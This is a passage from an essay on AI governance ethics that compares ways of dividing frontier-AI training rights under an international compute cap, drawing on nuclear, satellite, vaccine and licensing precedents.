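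It is also unclear why the United States as a whole should be rewarded. The American state did contribute through its universities, research grants and courts. But a nurse in Ohio did no more to build frontier AI than a nurse in Nairobi, and only the nurse in Ohio would share in a national quota that recognised the achievement.

Desert also fits badly with the reason for having a cap. If frontier AI is dangerous enough to ration, the developers who pushed it furthest did the most to create the danger, and the rule would give their countries the most permission to continue. Defenders can reply that these developers acted lawfully, made useful products and did much of the safety research. A licensing body would then have to weigh the good against the harm to decide what anyone deserved, and counting chips would not help it do so.

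### Plans made under the old rules

A third defence starts from the plans people have made. In 2000, carbon dioxide emissions averaged 11.4 tonnes per person in highly industrialised countries and 2.1 tonnes in developing countries. According to Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, rich countries would have to cut emissions per person by 82% to 95% to reach a fair level. Yet people there have chosen careers, homes and families on the assumption that they could go on living roughly as they do. Meyer and Sanklecha ask what moral weight this assumption has.

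Meyer and Sanklecha judge the expectation legitimate in two senses. It was a sensible prediction, because the laws behind it had long been in place and there was no good reason to expect them to break down. It was also politically legitimate, assuming the states concerned are legitimate, because their laws allowed people to act on it. Whether acting on it was morally permissible is a further question. Ignorance is no excuse after 1995, when the UN's climate panel published its second report. But someone who cut her emissions alone might have to give up attending a distant university or a whole career, with almost no effect on the climate, and people are not usually morally required to make large sacrifices for nothing. Meyer and Sanklecha still expect her to avoid waste, such as using an inefficient light bulb when a better one gives the same light.

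They conclude that people's expectations are a reason to introduce a collective solution with as little disruption as its purpose allows, but do not entitle people to carry on as before. In a later article, *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2014) argue that frustrating these expectations would do people significant harm.

The AI industry has similar expectations on a very large scale. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, pension funds hold their shares and utilities are building power stations for them. A government that signed a cap could fairly ask for notice, a gradual reduction and perhaps help for the places that lost most. Converging on some other rule over ten years would meet that request, while a permanent American share of 72% would go far beyond it.

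Much of the harm would also be avoidable. Under a cap on training, companies could still use their chips to run existing models, as MIRI's draft allows. And as Meyer and Sanklecha say of climate laws, restraint burdens each person less once most people comply, because she no longer falls behind her neighbours. An American company that stopped training alone might lose its business, but it would lose much less if its competitors stopped too.

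Investors have also had some warning. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for tighter regulation, and that other industry leaders wanted a temporary moratorium. Anyone who bought shares after that knew that the rules might change. Investors could reply that governments ignored these calls and often encouraged AI development, so it was reasonable to expect the rules to stay the same. This reply has force under Meyer and Sanklecha's test, at least until a treaty looks likely.

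The harder problem is that others besides the leaders have plans too. A student in Nairobi may have spent years training to build AI systems, and governments without a frontier developer may be spending heavily to create one. The leaders have more money at stake, but the student may lose a larger part of what she has. If expectations count, the licensing body has to count hers as well, and the argument then supports a gentle transition for everybody rather than large shares for the leading countries.

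### What the leaders will sign

Negotiators would probably hear the argument from feasibility most often. The United States can build frontier AI without a treaty and nobody can force it to stop, so it would not accept the 4% share that a population rule would give it. That is very likely true, but an agreement that governments can accept may still be unfair.

The feasibility argument depends on a state's bargaining power, not on how it acquired its capability. If American companies had built the same data centres with the same effort, but the United States depended so heavily on other countries that it would sign any treaty, the feasibility argument would disappear. Any claims it had from first possession, desert or investment would be as strong as before. A state that had stolen all its chips, on the other hand, would have a strong feasibility argument if it could wreck the treaty.

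The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives the example of a kidnapper who tells a parent that children should be with their parents, that this child will not come home without a ransom, and that the parent should therefore pay. The parent may well conclude that he should pay, but the kidnapper cannot use the argument to justify himself, because he is the reason the child won't otherwise come home. Bovens makes a similar comparison with the Mafia. Conceding to its demands may prevent a bloodbath without being fair. In the same way, the United States could not cite its own refusal to sign as a reason why it was entitled to more. An American president might say that the refusal was not hers, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The same objection would then apply to the senators.

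Feasibility still matters. If frontier AI could kill everyone, an unfair treaty that worked would be better for the Kenyan engineers than a fair one that nobody joined. But a concession that other states make only because they have to should be as small as possible and end when it is no longer necessary, though the most important treaty of this kind has not worked that way.

### The nuclear precedent

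Emery-Xu and colleagues find that stopping powerful military technologies from spreading beyond the states that have them is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent. Their example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had held its first test in October 1964. Every other state that joins has to renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspections.

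This rule is cruder than a proportional share. Britain got the same status as the United States with a small fraction of its weapons, and the treaty puts no ceiling on anybody's arsenal. One clear advantage is that the cut-off fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by testing a bomb during that time. A compute regime that used a past date would likewise remove the incentive to buy chips before signing.

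The other parties received several promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty also left its duration open, with a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods.

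Many governments were unconvinced at first. The bulletin of the IAEA, which carries out the inspections, reported that in the 1968 UN vote on the treaty, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and twenty-one states abstained, including France, Brazil and India. All twenty-five except India later joined. In total, 191 states have joined, more than for nearly any other arms-control agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has not admitted it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

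India's objection was about fairness as well as security. It wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations that balanced everyone else's. Instead, the treaty let them keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament, while India would have had to give up even peaceful nuclear explosions. It would also have had to renounce the bomb when China, a neighbour it had fought in 1962, already had one. An Indian foreign minister later called the system "nuclear apartheid". India first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for counting as a nuclear-weapon state. Moving the cutoff would require an amendment approved by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, can therefore join only by disarming.

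A fixed cutoff date for AI would create the same problem for any country that developed frontier capability a few years later, while a movable date would encourage countries to race to qualify. Negotiators could reduce the damage with a rule for admitting new licence holders without the consent of existing ones. The nuclear treaty has no such rule.

The promises to the other parties have had mixed results. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have them. In 1995 the non-nuclear states agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, although a fixed extension might have kept more pressure on the others to disarm. Article IV has caused disputes because the equipment that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Iran has long claimed the right to enrich under this article. A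 treaty that let everyone use compute for peaceful purposes but only a few use it for frontier training would face similar disputes about what a data centre was for.

Iran is also testing how firmly the treaty binds a state that feels threatened. Article X lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In September the head of Iran's security council said that a decision on leaving would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). In November parliament was still considering withdrawal, and the foreign ministry said that Iran remained a party and had not decided (Sputnik, *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, 2026). Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea (Мельникова, *Скорого выхода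 Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, 2026).

Near-universal membership shows that states will join a treaty that openly favours a few of them, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Most governments did not want nuclear weapons, and many had an ally's protection. Giving up the chance to build a technology that might run much of their economy would be a larger sacrifice. The five nuclear powers also gave up very little, whereas a compute cap would limit the leading AI states too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and note that the great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those they support for others.

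### Buying a share: the first Intelsat

The nuclear treaty fixed each country's status by what it had done before a certain date, whereas Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, let countries pay for their share. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that works on advanced AI, the United States had the technology to build the network alone but preferred a joint system, partly for the sake of its reputation in the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries.

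Members contributed capital and paid for the service they used. In return they got a say in the system, a return on their investment, free access to its inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. Their votes were based on their expected use of the network, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which raised the American figure further.

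The United States kept control because all later members together could hold at most 17% of the votes and the American share could never fall below 50.5%. But it could not make fourteen kinds of important decision alone, because these required votes worth another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them permanently. In practice the members decided most things unanimously.

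The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms as an interim deal, on condition that everyone negotiate a permanent one later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the country used the network, moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself, and created an assembly in which each state had one vote.

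This is a more attractive kind of grandfathering than the nuclear treaty's. A country could increase its share by using the network more, and the members with the most votes also paid the most. The founders' advantage shrank within nine years because they had agreed to renegotiate. Yet telephone traffic in 1964 largely reflected wealth, and the 17% limit meant that the dozens of poorer countries that joined later could never outvote the founders, however much they used the network or paid.

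Forethought offers Intelsat as one possible model for a joint project to build human-level AI. US allies might get better terms than they did in Intelsat, since the United States depends on them more for AI than it did for satellites. But buying a share in a network gets a country a service and a voice in how the network is run. A treaty that sold development rights in the same way would still allocate them to countries with money.

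### Buying a share: Open Global Investment

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an Open Global Investment model, in which private companies would keep developing the most advanced AI under their home government's regulation, but people, pension funds and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in them on the stock market. A country without a frontier developer could then own part of a company based elsewhere. Bostrom sees it as an advantage that AI companies and their investors would accept this more readily than nationalisation, and that a project would need the approval of both the company and the government that regulates it.

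A government that bought shares would acquire a claim to profits and a few votes at shareholders' meetings, but not a licence. The home government would still regulate the company and could presumably restrict foreign shareholders whenever it thought its security was at stake. The model is therefore a form of benefit sharing for countries that can pay for it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, could buy far more shares than Kenya could.

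Even Kenya's few shares might do less for fairness than they seem to, because the price of AI companies already reflects what investors expect them to earn. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $1 billion in its first funding round to about $170 billion in 2025. Buying at the later price would protect Kenya to some extent if AI earned much more than investors expected, but the earlier increase would stay with the founders and early investors.

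Critics who worry about catastrophic risk have another objection to this. They think founders and early backers made a disaster more likely, and they do not want a plan for the future to legitimise these people's enormous gains. Those who refused to invest because of the risk would end up with nothing. This is the objection to desert again, applied to money instead of development rights.

Bostrom replies by appealing to legitimate expectations. People invested their time and money under the existing rules, he argues, so there should be a presumption against confiscating the results. He adds that governments could still tax the results heavily, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above a trillion dollars. This may be fair between an American founder and an American nurse, but it does little for a nurse in Nairobi, because the tax would go to the United States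 Treasury.

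## Allocation by need

Allocating development rights by capability or wealth would leave countries like Kenya with almost nothing. Allocating them by need would give the largest shares to the countries whose people lack the most. Many people think medicine and food aid should be allocated this way, but it is less clear what it would mean for a country to need a right to build frontier AI.

### Enough for everyone, or the worst off first

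Need can mean falling short of a standard. On this view, called sufficiency, justice requires everyone to have enough, and inequality above that level does not matter in itself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended it in 1987. Need can also be a matter of degree. Derek Parfit described a view, now usually called prioritarianism, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are, so a person's claim weakens as her life improves but never disappears.

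Suppose a licensing body can pay for a medical AI service in either Chad or Chile. The priority and sufficiency views both favour Chad. If the choice is between Chile and Switzerland, and people in both already have enough, the priority view still favours Chile, but the sufficiency view gives no reason to prefer it. Sufficiency can also neglect the worst off, because a body that tried to lift as many people as possible over the threshold for having enough would help those just below it and not those too far below to reach it.

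A simple sufficiency rule would be:

*a country's share = its people's total shortfall ÷ the world's total shortfall*

Extreme poverty is a crude measure of shortfall, but figures for it exist. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) estimates that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Roughly 80 million of them are in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If a licensing body divided the illustrative cap of 10^27 FLOP a year by headcount among the extremely poor, Congo would get about 11%, enough for one frontier run a year, although only about one in five people there has electricity. The United States and China would get close to nothing.

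The arithmetic is correct, but the quota does not follow from need. A country's claim to something it needs is only as strong as the purpose is urgent, and the claim fails if the country could achieve that purpose more easily in another way. Congo urgently needs clinics, schools and power stations, and a frontier training run is a very indirect way to get them.

### The argument from capabilities

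Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, apply the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach to AI. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires that everyone reach a threshold level of each. Sahebi and Formosa prefer her approach to measures such as national income because people differ in what they can do with the same resources.

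Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI makes these thresholds harder to reach in poorer countries. The industry depends on minerals mined in dangerous conditions and on low-paid workers who label traumatic material. Governments and companies can use AI for surveillance, or to flood another country with false news. Most of the benefits go to rich countries, partly because more than half of online content is in English and chatbots do worse in languages such as Javanese. Many of the people harmed are already near or below the thresholds, so Sahebi and Formosa conclude that AI's "downward pressure" on their capabilities is a matter of global justice.

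They concede that the thresholds are hard to locate, and that some of their concerns apply equally to smartphones and fridges. They also don't measure the pressure. This matters little for showing that something is wrong, but a licensing body would need to know how much each country is owed.

Sahebi and Formosa's remedies include pre-deployment assessments of how AI systems affect capabilities, programmes to share benefits, labour standards, and investment in digital infrastructure and neglected languages. They do not include a right to develop frontier AI, and the capabilities approach helps to explain why. A quota is a resource, and the approach judges resources by what people can do with them. Sahebi and Formosa cite research that found poor data infrastructure to be a major obstacle to adopting AI in Cambodia and Senegal, and a frontier quota would not remove that obstacle.

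One of their complaints does concern voting. The United States, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, China write AI rules that other countries have to live with but had little part in making. Anyone who counts control over one's environment as a basic capability has good reason to want poorer countries to have votes in the licensing body, whatever share of compute they get.

### Vaccines by population or by need

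Governments faced a similar choice in 2020, when they expected Covid-19 vaccines to be scarce. The World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and divide them among participating countries. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for the doses of 92 poorer countries.

WHO (2020) planned to allocate vaccine in proportion to population at first. Each country would get enough for 3% of its people, which would cover health and social care workers in most places. Further batches would bring the total to 20%, which would cover most of those at highest risk. If vaccine was still very scarce after that, countries with faster-spreading outbreaks or weaker health systems would receive doses sooner.

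WHO's ethics advisers had put ending the pandemic first and meeting the greatest need second. The case for allocating first by population was largely practical. Nobody knew where the pandemic would be worst when a vaccine arrived. With a fixed percentage, each government knew in advance roughly what it would get, and WHO hoped this certainty would persuade more of them to join. By February 2021, 182 countries had joined, according to Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues (2021), in *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines*.

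Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) argued in *Science* that this rule confused equal concern with identical treatment, because two countries of the same size can suffer very differently from the same disease. They argued that it would be unethical to distribute HIV drugs by population, and donors instead send them where there is HIV.

Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, has three phases. In the first, vaccine goes to the countries where each dose would prevent the greatest loss of years of life. The calculation uses one life expectancy for everyone, so a death at thirty counts the same in Malawi as in Japan, and more than a death at eighty. The second phase also counts the poverty and lost national income that a dose would prevent. In the third, countries with higher transmission go first until every country can stop the spread. The model therefore combines doing the most good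 with priority for the disadvantaged, who more often die young.

The evidence did not clearly favour either side. Modelling in *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* found that allocating two billion doses by population would be both efficient and equitable. But *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* points out that some territories received enough doses to start vaccinating low-priority groups while others had not finished vaccinating high-priority ones. *Combatting Covid-19* calls the Fair Priority Model unethically selective and adds that it offers little guidance on allocation between countries. The second criticism is odd, since the model ranks countries by what a dose would achieve in each.

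Neither rule governed most of the supply. Rich countries bought vaccine directly from manufacturers, and a WHO official told the Pulitzer Center that such deals were "a danger in a way" to the scheme. Rich countries then offered vaccine to all their citizens while the poorest could not cover even their health workers, as *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* notes. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. By that December its allocation group had approved 730 million, less than a tenth of the eight billion doses people had received worldwide, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*. Donors had also earmarked many of the doses they gave for particular countries.

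This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A vaccine dose mainly protects the person who gets it, so it is more like compute for serving users than like a training run, which produces a model that can serve millions. Emanuel and colleagues let governments favour their own citizens only until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, after which spare doses should go abroad. Nobody has identified a similar point at which a country has enough AI. Emanuel and colleagues would also rarely withhold vaccines from a country because its government was unjust, since its people would suffer. That seems right for medical AI too, but a government that misuses a frontier model can hurt people in other countries.

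COVAX also distributed doses but did not reallocate the right to manufacture them. The closer parallel to a right to develop AI is a compulsory licence. World Trade Organization rules allow governments to issue these licences, which let a firm make a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent. Critics consider the licences insufficient to widen access, and a country without a vaccine factory gains little from permission to make vaccines.

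### Access without a right to build

The main objection to dividing development rights by need is that people can benefit from AI without developing it. Dennis and colleagues write that most people "almost certainly will not need to develop their own systems" to do so. Many people do lack internet access or can't afford AI services. In 2023, 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, and in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Cables, cheap phones and lower prices would help with these problems, and none of them requires a licence to develop frontier AI.

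A frontier project would also compete with them for money. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for a single leading training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. If Congo sold its quota, or if a licence holder elsewhere paid a levy, the government could spend the proceeds on whatever its people needed most.

Need may even count against spreading development more widely. If frontier AI helped someone engineer a pathogen, the disease would cross borders, and poor countries would have the least money and the weakest hospitals to deal with it. People who give priority to the worst off therefore have a particular reason to want few frontier projects, provided those projects serve everyone.

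That proviso is essential because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim that everyone should benefit from transformative technology concerns what people are owed, not whether they will receive it.

### Suppliers and their promises

Access to someone else's system lasts only as long as the supplier allows. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could use their control to extract concessions, as countries that control oil or financial networks do now. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, among them Venezuela and Syria. Rules on chips can also change abruptly. A week before the American chip ceilings were due to take effect in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the new administration intended to repeal them but had not made a final decision. A government planning a data centre could not have known how many chips it would be able to buy.

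A right to develop frontier AI would reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers less than it seems to. The country would still have to import chips, so it would depend on chip sellers instead of sellers of model access. Depending on chip sellers is somewhat safer, because chips keep working after a dispute with the seller, while a cloud service can be cut off the same day. But a country could get this benefit by owning chips, without training frontier models.

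Defenders of a right to build can argue that control matters for its own sake. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to "independently develop, adopt, and regulate technologies" in line with its people's values and needs. Nussbaum's list gives this some support, since people lose some control over their surroundings if foreign systems help run their schools and courts and reflect foreign attitudes. Sahebi and Formosa cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers aligned strongly with American culture.

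Self-determination in this sense is an important interest, but it does not require a frontier project. A country can regulate systems it did not build and adapt downloadable models to its own languages and laws. If every country that did not train frontier models counted as subjected, nearly all countries, including France and Japan, would be subject to the United States or China, and a cap strict enough to be useful would not leave room for all of them to run frontier projects. The argument better supports training engineers and giving countries a vote on the rules.

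The reply based on broken promises is harder to answer. COVAX is one example. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent, but removed the cap in 2025. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that poorer countries have seldom received a fair return for genetic material that researchers in richer countries use, for example to make pandemic medicines. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that planned on promised benefits and didn't receive them could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had promised anything.

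A treaty could give each country a conditional right to start a frontier project if its suppliers defaulted. The threat would be weak unless the country already had engineers and chips, which would take years to assemble. It would also be a strange penalty, because the drafters believe an extra frontier project would put everybody at risk. A better treaty would make suppliers deposit money that recipients could claim if the services stopped.

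### Benefit sharing as the rival answer

Supporters of benefit sharing would meet need directly and leave frontier development where it is. Dennis and colleagues divide the options by what is shared. Rich countries could share the inputs to AI, such as compute, data and training for engineers. Sharing inputs does the most for self-determination, but it also makes dangerous development easier, and one input is of little use without the others. They could share access through subsidies, lower prices or models that anyone can download, though nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous. Or they could share money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. Money is the most flexible benefit, but it would have to come from companies and taxpayers.

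Dennis and colleagues leave open whether countries should receive equal amounts, amounts proportional to their populations, or more if they are poorer. Need is a much better basis for answering that question than for deciding who develops frontier AI, because money and access can be given in small amounts to whoever lacks them.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a treaty whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together stop non-members from undercutting them, partly by withholding chips. The benefits would compensate members for the restrictions, as the ozone treaties compensate poorer countries. O'Keefe thinks recipients should take the lead in deciding what would make the bargain attractive. They might choose subsidised access, help with adapting models, computing power to run them, or cash.

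His main worry is that a recipient could take chips and model weights and then leave the treaty. Benefits must therefore be valuable to those who stay but useless, or at least harmless, to those who leave. The easiest way to achieve this is to offer things that the supplier can switch off, but recipients worry that the supplier could then cut them off even if they comply.

Compensation also differs from allocation by need because it goes to countries that give something up or could cause trouble by refusing, and these are seldom the poorest. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, urged the American government to support useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Its list of partners to court begins with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit sharing to become another instrument of rivalry between the United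 States and China. They hope that countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, will demand better terms, but Chad would gain from that only if India bargained for Chad as well.

A state that gave up its own frontier programme might want more than benefits in return. Suppose China agreed to stop in exchange for American money, medicines and access to models. If American systems then pulled far ahead, Washington could break its promise with few consequences, and China would have lost its best means of responding. China would therefore have reason to ask for shared power, such as votes on which systems to build and how to use them, or for technology that it could keep. Benefits and power overlap, since a large enough payment that nobody can take back also makes a country more powerful. A partner that was strong enough could still ignore China's votes, so China would also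 want inspections, and would want each side to give things up in small steps that it could reverse. This argument does not depend on need, and it favours countries that have a programme to give up.

### What developing countries asked for in 2026

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to be held in the Global South. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, reported in May that 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration. Its themes include "democratising AI resources", and the signatories stressed open-source AI and respect for national sovereignty. Speakers asked richer countries to treat innovators from developing countries as co-creators of AI instead of consumers.

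At the summit the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He had written in 2025 that such a fund would help every country secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This is a sufficiency standard that covers the means of building AI as well as access to it.

The demand at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July was for more freedom. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," said Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, who argued that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities of AI (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Enkhbayar no longer speaks for his government, and his hosts were courting poorer countries with offers of training and infrastructure. But under a cap, countries that have barely started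 developing AI would have to accept limits, and others are likely to make the same complaint.

The requests reported from both meetings were for resources, skills and room to grow. Nobody had much reason to ask for a frontier licence, because no cap yet makes licences scarce. The sums involved also suggest a smaller aim than frontier development. If Guterres's fund were split equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get about $23 million. That would buy about 740 H100s at the 2025 price if it were all spent on chips. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in sixteen days, but a run of 10^26 would take more than four years.

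Under MIRI's draft, any run that used all those chips for more than about four hours would need advance approval. For a country with $23 million to spend, the speed and fairness of those approvals would matter more than who held the frontier licences.

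## Allocation by demonstrated safety competence

An inspector deciding whether to approve a country's training run would need a standard, and the obvious one is whether the people running it can keep it safe. Even someone who doubts that any country deserves a right to build frontier AI could agree that reckless developers should not have one. Unlike population, need and existing capability, which are facts about the claimants, safety competence matters because of what a project might do to everyone else.

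### Risk without consent

The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Frontier development exposes people everywhere to a risk of serious harm.
2. Nearly all of them have not agreed to bear it.
3. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without their agreement unless the risk is acceptably low.
4. Some developers can keep the risk that low and others cannot.

It follows that only developers who can keep the risk that low should have a development right.

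Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did at least ask them. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, OpenAI's next model might put at risk.

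Asking each affected person for informed consent would not work, because informed consent as doctors understand it gives each person a veto, and nobody could then carry out any large project that affected many people. Häggström therefore looks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like that exists now. Even if it did, American voters could not consent on behalf of Kenyans. So the most careful company in California would still be imposing a risk on people who had no say, and a safety test cannot replace a vote on whether anyone should build frontier AI at all.

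The third step requires a figure for acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström does not give his own figure, but he judges the current risk to be well into double digits and thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release a model. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the cumulative risk would exceed 50% after 35 releases, since 0.98^35 is about 0.49.

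A licensing body would therefore have to limit the total. If N projects each carry an independent risk r, the combined risk is:

*1 − (1 − r)^N*

If the limit on total risk were 2% and each project carried a risk of 0.2%, the body could issue ten licences. If developers halved the risk per project, it could issue twenty. Nobody can measure probabilities this small for AI, so the numbers are only illustrative. But under this formula, better safety methods would make room for more licences, whoever held them, so countries without a project have a reason to want those methods to improve and spread.

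### A condition, not a share

Governments already license drivers, doctors and pharmacists. *Licensing Parents* (LaFollette, 1980) argues that licensing is justified when an activity can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and examiners have a moderately reliable way of finding out who is competent. The paper also argues that parents should need licences. Few people have accepted that conclusion, but the conditions fit driving, medicine and pharmacy well.

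On this account, people have a right to drive only if they are competent, so an examiner who fails a bad driver does not violate her rights. The Kenyan engineers could have the same kind of right to build frontier AI. They asked why the danger should stop them and not a company in California. A difference in competence would be a relevant answer, provided examiners had tested both by the same standard and only the company had passed.

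If both passed, competence would give no further reason to favour either. A driver who scores 95% in her test is not allowed to drive further than one who scores 85%. Similarly, LaFollette said his parental licence would "exclude only the very bad ones". He did not think anyone could distinguish finely between good and less good parents, and his scheme did not require it.

Suppose the pass mark for states is 80, and state A scores 95 and state B 85. If the licensing body divided quotas in proportion to scores, A would get 53% and B 47%. This split is hard to justify on grounds of risk. If both projects are acceptably safe, outsiders have no complaint about risk against either. If outsiders want the lowest possible risk, they should want A to do all the work.

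Safety scores could matter more if licences were very scarce. If the world had only one frontier project, it would be odd to draw lots between an excellent team and a barely adequate one. But the excellent team would be chosen to protect everyone else, much as a hospital picks its best surgeon for a difficult operation, so its country would not earn a larger share of the income or more votes. The licensing body would also need a test that could rank good applicants, which is much harder than identifying reckless ones.

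### A careful small country and a careless large one

A rule based on competence would make Estonia eligible if it had a strict regulator, cautious engineers and 2,000 H100s. It would exclude a much larger country with two million chips if that country's leading developer regularly released models before it had finished testing them.

Estonia might not gain much from being eligible, since eligibility would not give it a quota or more chips. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, its chips would need about nineteen months for one run of 10^26 FLOP. A safety test could not settle how large a quota or how many chips Estonia should have. That would take another principle, such as equal shares or shares based on population.

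The larger country would be ineligible however many chips it had and however much it had contributed to AI. But its people would still need medicine and schooling, and most of them would have had nothing to do with their developer's carelessness. So a failed test would be a reason to withhold a licence but not benefits. The refusal should also be open to review. LaFollette wants people who fail to be able to reapply easily and repeatedly, partly because the test will wrongly fail some of them.

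Estonia would also struggle to demonstrate competence at something it had never done. A licensing body could let it gain experience under supervision, as learner drivers do, for example by approving a closely inspected run at 10^24 FLOP, then one at 10^25, and only then a frontier run. If the body counted only experience with frontier models, the competence test would become another form of grandfathering.

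### Certifying states

It is also unclear who should have to pass the test. Developers are the obvious candidates, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to government oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. That is a weak condition of eligibility, since a developer can cooperate with inspectors and still be careless.

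Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose testing governments instead of companies. Their scheme, which they call jurisdictional certification, would work in roughly this order:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and set up an International AI Organization (IAIO).
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator. In one version the regulator licenses models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
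3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. Other states refuse to import products made with AI from a state that lacks a certificate. They can also stop selling it chips and models.
5. In a stricter version, a state has to adopt these trade restrictions itself before it can get a certificate.

The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a state that breaks the rules is a burden, so each government hopes that another will do it. If every certified state had already written the restrictions into its law, they would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement could unravel if a state with a large market left.

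The scheme is modelled mainly on practice in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judges whether a country's controls on money laundering achieve eleven intended outcomes, and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

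A good ICAO audit does not entitle a country to any particular number of flights, and IAIO certification would likewise not entitle a state to any particular amount of AI development. The scheme does not cap the world's total development. If negotiators added a cap, the certified states would still have to agree on how to divide it.

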